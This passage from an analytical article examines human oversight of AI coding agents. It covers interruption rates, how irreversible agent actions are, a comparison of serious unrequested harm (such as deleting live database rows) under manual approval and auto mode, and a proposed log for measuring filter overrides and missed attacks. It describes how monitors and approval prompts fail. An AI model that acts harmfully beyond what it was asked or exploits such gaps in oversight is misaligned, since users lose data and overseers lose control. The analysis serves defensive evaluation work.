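Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

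That explanation is reasonable, but there are others. People who go on to use Claude Code 750 times may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who have turned off prompts also have to interrupt the agent to object, because they can't do so at a prompt before each action.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Other common reasons were that the user had already received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Preventing a harmful action isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists. The interruptions are evidence that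 many users are watching the agent, but not that those users would notice an attack.

An interruption can also come too late. A command that deletes files may finish before the user has read it, whereas a confirmation holds the command back until the user answers. Long runs are harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that watching and interrupting requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track, and that it is less likely to work when they run several agents at once.

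Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product were also improving, so this doesn't show that intervening less raised the success rate.

When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Most of these questions were therefore about what the user wanted rather than whether a command was safe.

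The study also covers nearly a million actions by agents that other companies run through Anthropic's API. Claude judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once in 125 actions, compared with once in 14 under manual approval in OpenAI's snapshot. The two sets of actions are quite different, but the gap suggests that many routine prompts are for actions the user could undo.

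### Serious harm under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic has also compared how often harm occurs in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a fully reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible damage across a company scored 10.

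Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

The comparison covers real work with real consequences, unlike the tester experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them with serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged all 12 in each mode, but flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

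The users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Users of the two modes may therefore have differed in experience, the tasks they gave the agent or how much access it had. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more code changes. Randomly assigning users to the two modes would avoid it.

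"Manual approval" may not mean that a person approved the harmful action. About half of command-line users had allow-rules, so some of the damage may have come from commands that ran without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't separate this damage from damage caused by commands a person approved when prompted. If most of the harm came through allow-rules, the problem would be that people avoid prompts rather than that they answer them badly.

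Anthropic reports no human check of the model's grades. It also doesn't say whether the model could detect which mode a session had used, or how many sessions there were. With 200 sessions in each group, about 13 in one and five in the other would have been harmful, and chance could produce that difference. With 2,000 in each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The result is in the same direction as the tester experiment's, which makes it more believable, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It compares a filter with routine prompts, and a filter that asks the user after each flag might do better or worse than either.

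### The log that developers would need to publish

The two most useful numbers for filter-triggered confirmations are how often users override an alarm and how often they are right to do so. OpenAI says it monitors approval rates, delays and user overrides for Auto-review, but Trębacz and colleagues give no override rate. Anthropic reports approval rates for permission prompts in general, but not separately for those that follow a block.

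An override rate alone wouldn't show how well users judge alarms. In the decision model's example, a user who judged every alarm correctly and one who refused 4.3 per cent of them at random would both override 95.7 per cent. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out afterwards which flagged steps were harmful.

A developer could publish the necessary figures from a log like this:

| What to record | What it would reveal |
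|---|---|
| Each flag, with the filter's version, the type of action and whether the user could undo it | How often alarms occur, and for which actions |
| Whether a person or a program answered | How many alarms nobody saw |
| The wording of the dialog and the time taken to answer | Which dialogs people read |
| The number of earlier alarms and routine prompts that session and that week | How quickly *h* falls with repetition |
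| The answer, and whether the agent then finished the task | The override rate and the work saved |
| A later verdict on the flagged step, from a reviewer who doesn't know the user's answer | The values of *a* and *h* |
| The same verdict on a random sample of unflagged steps | How many attacks the filter misses |
| Sessions in which the user had switched the filter off | How much protection users remove |

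The reviewer shouldn't see the user's answer because it could influence the verdict. Treating the user's approval as proof that a step was harmless would be worse, because every attack a user approved would then count as a false alarm.

*h* is hard to measure because real attacks are rare. To estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, a developer would need roughly 100 flagged attacks. Finding that many would mean reviewing about 2,300 flags if 4.3 per cent of flags are real, or about 220,000 if only one step in 100,000 is harmful. A developer could instead occasionally show consenting users a harmless simulated attack, as some companies do with fake phishing emails. This would require far fewer alarms, but the simulated attacks would have to resemble real ones.

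Much of the technology for such a log already exists. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* describes how a company can export a record of each Copilot session, including model calls and tool use, to its own systems. But few developers seem to keep such records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20 per cent said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Raw logs would contain private code, messages and web pages, so a developer couldn't simply release them, but counts would be enough for most purposes. For each type of action, a developer could publish the number of harmless steps approved, harmless steps refused, harmful steps approved and harmful steps refused. Anyone could then calculate *a* and *h* without access to the logs.
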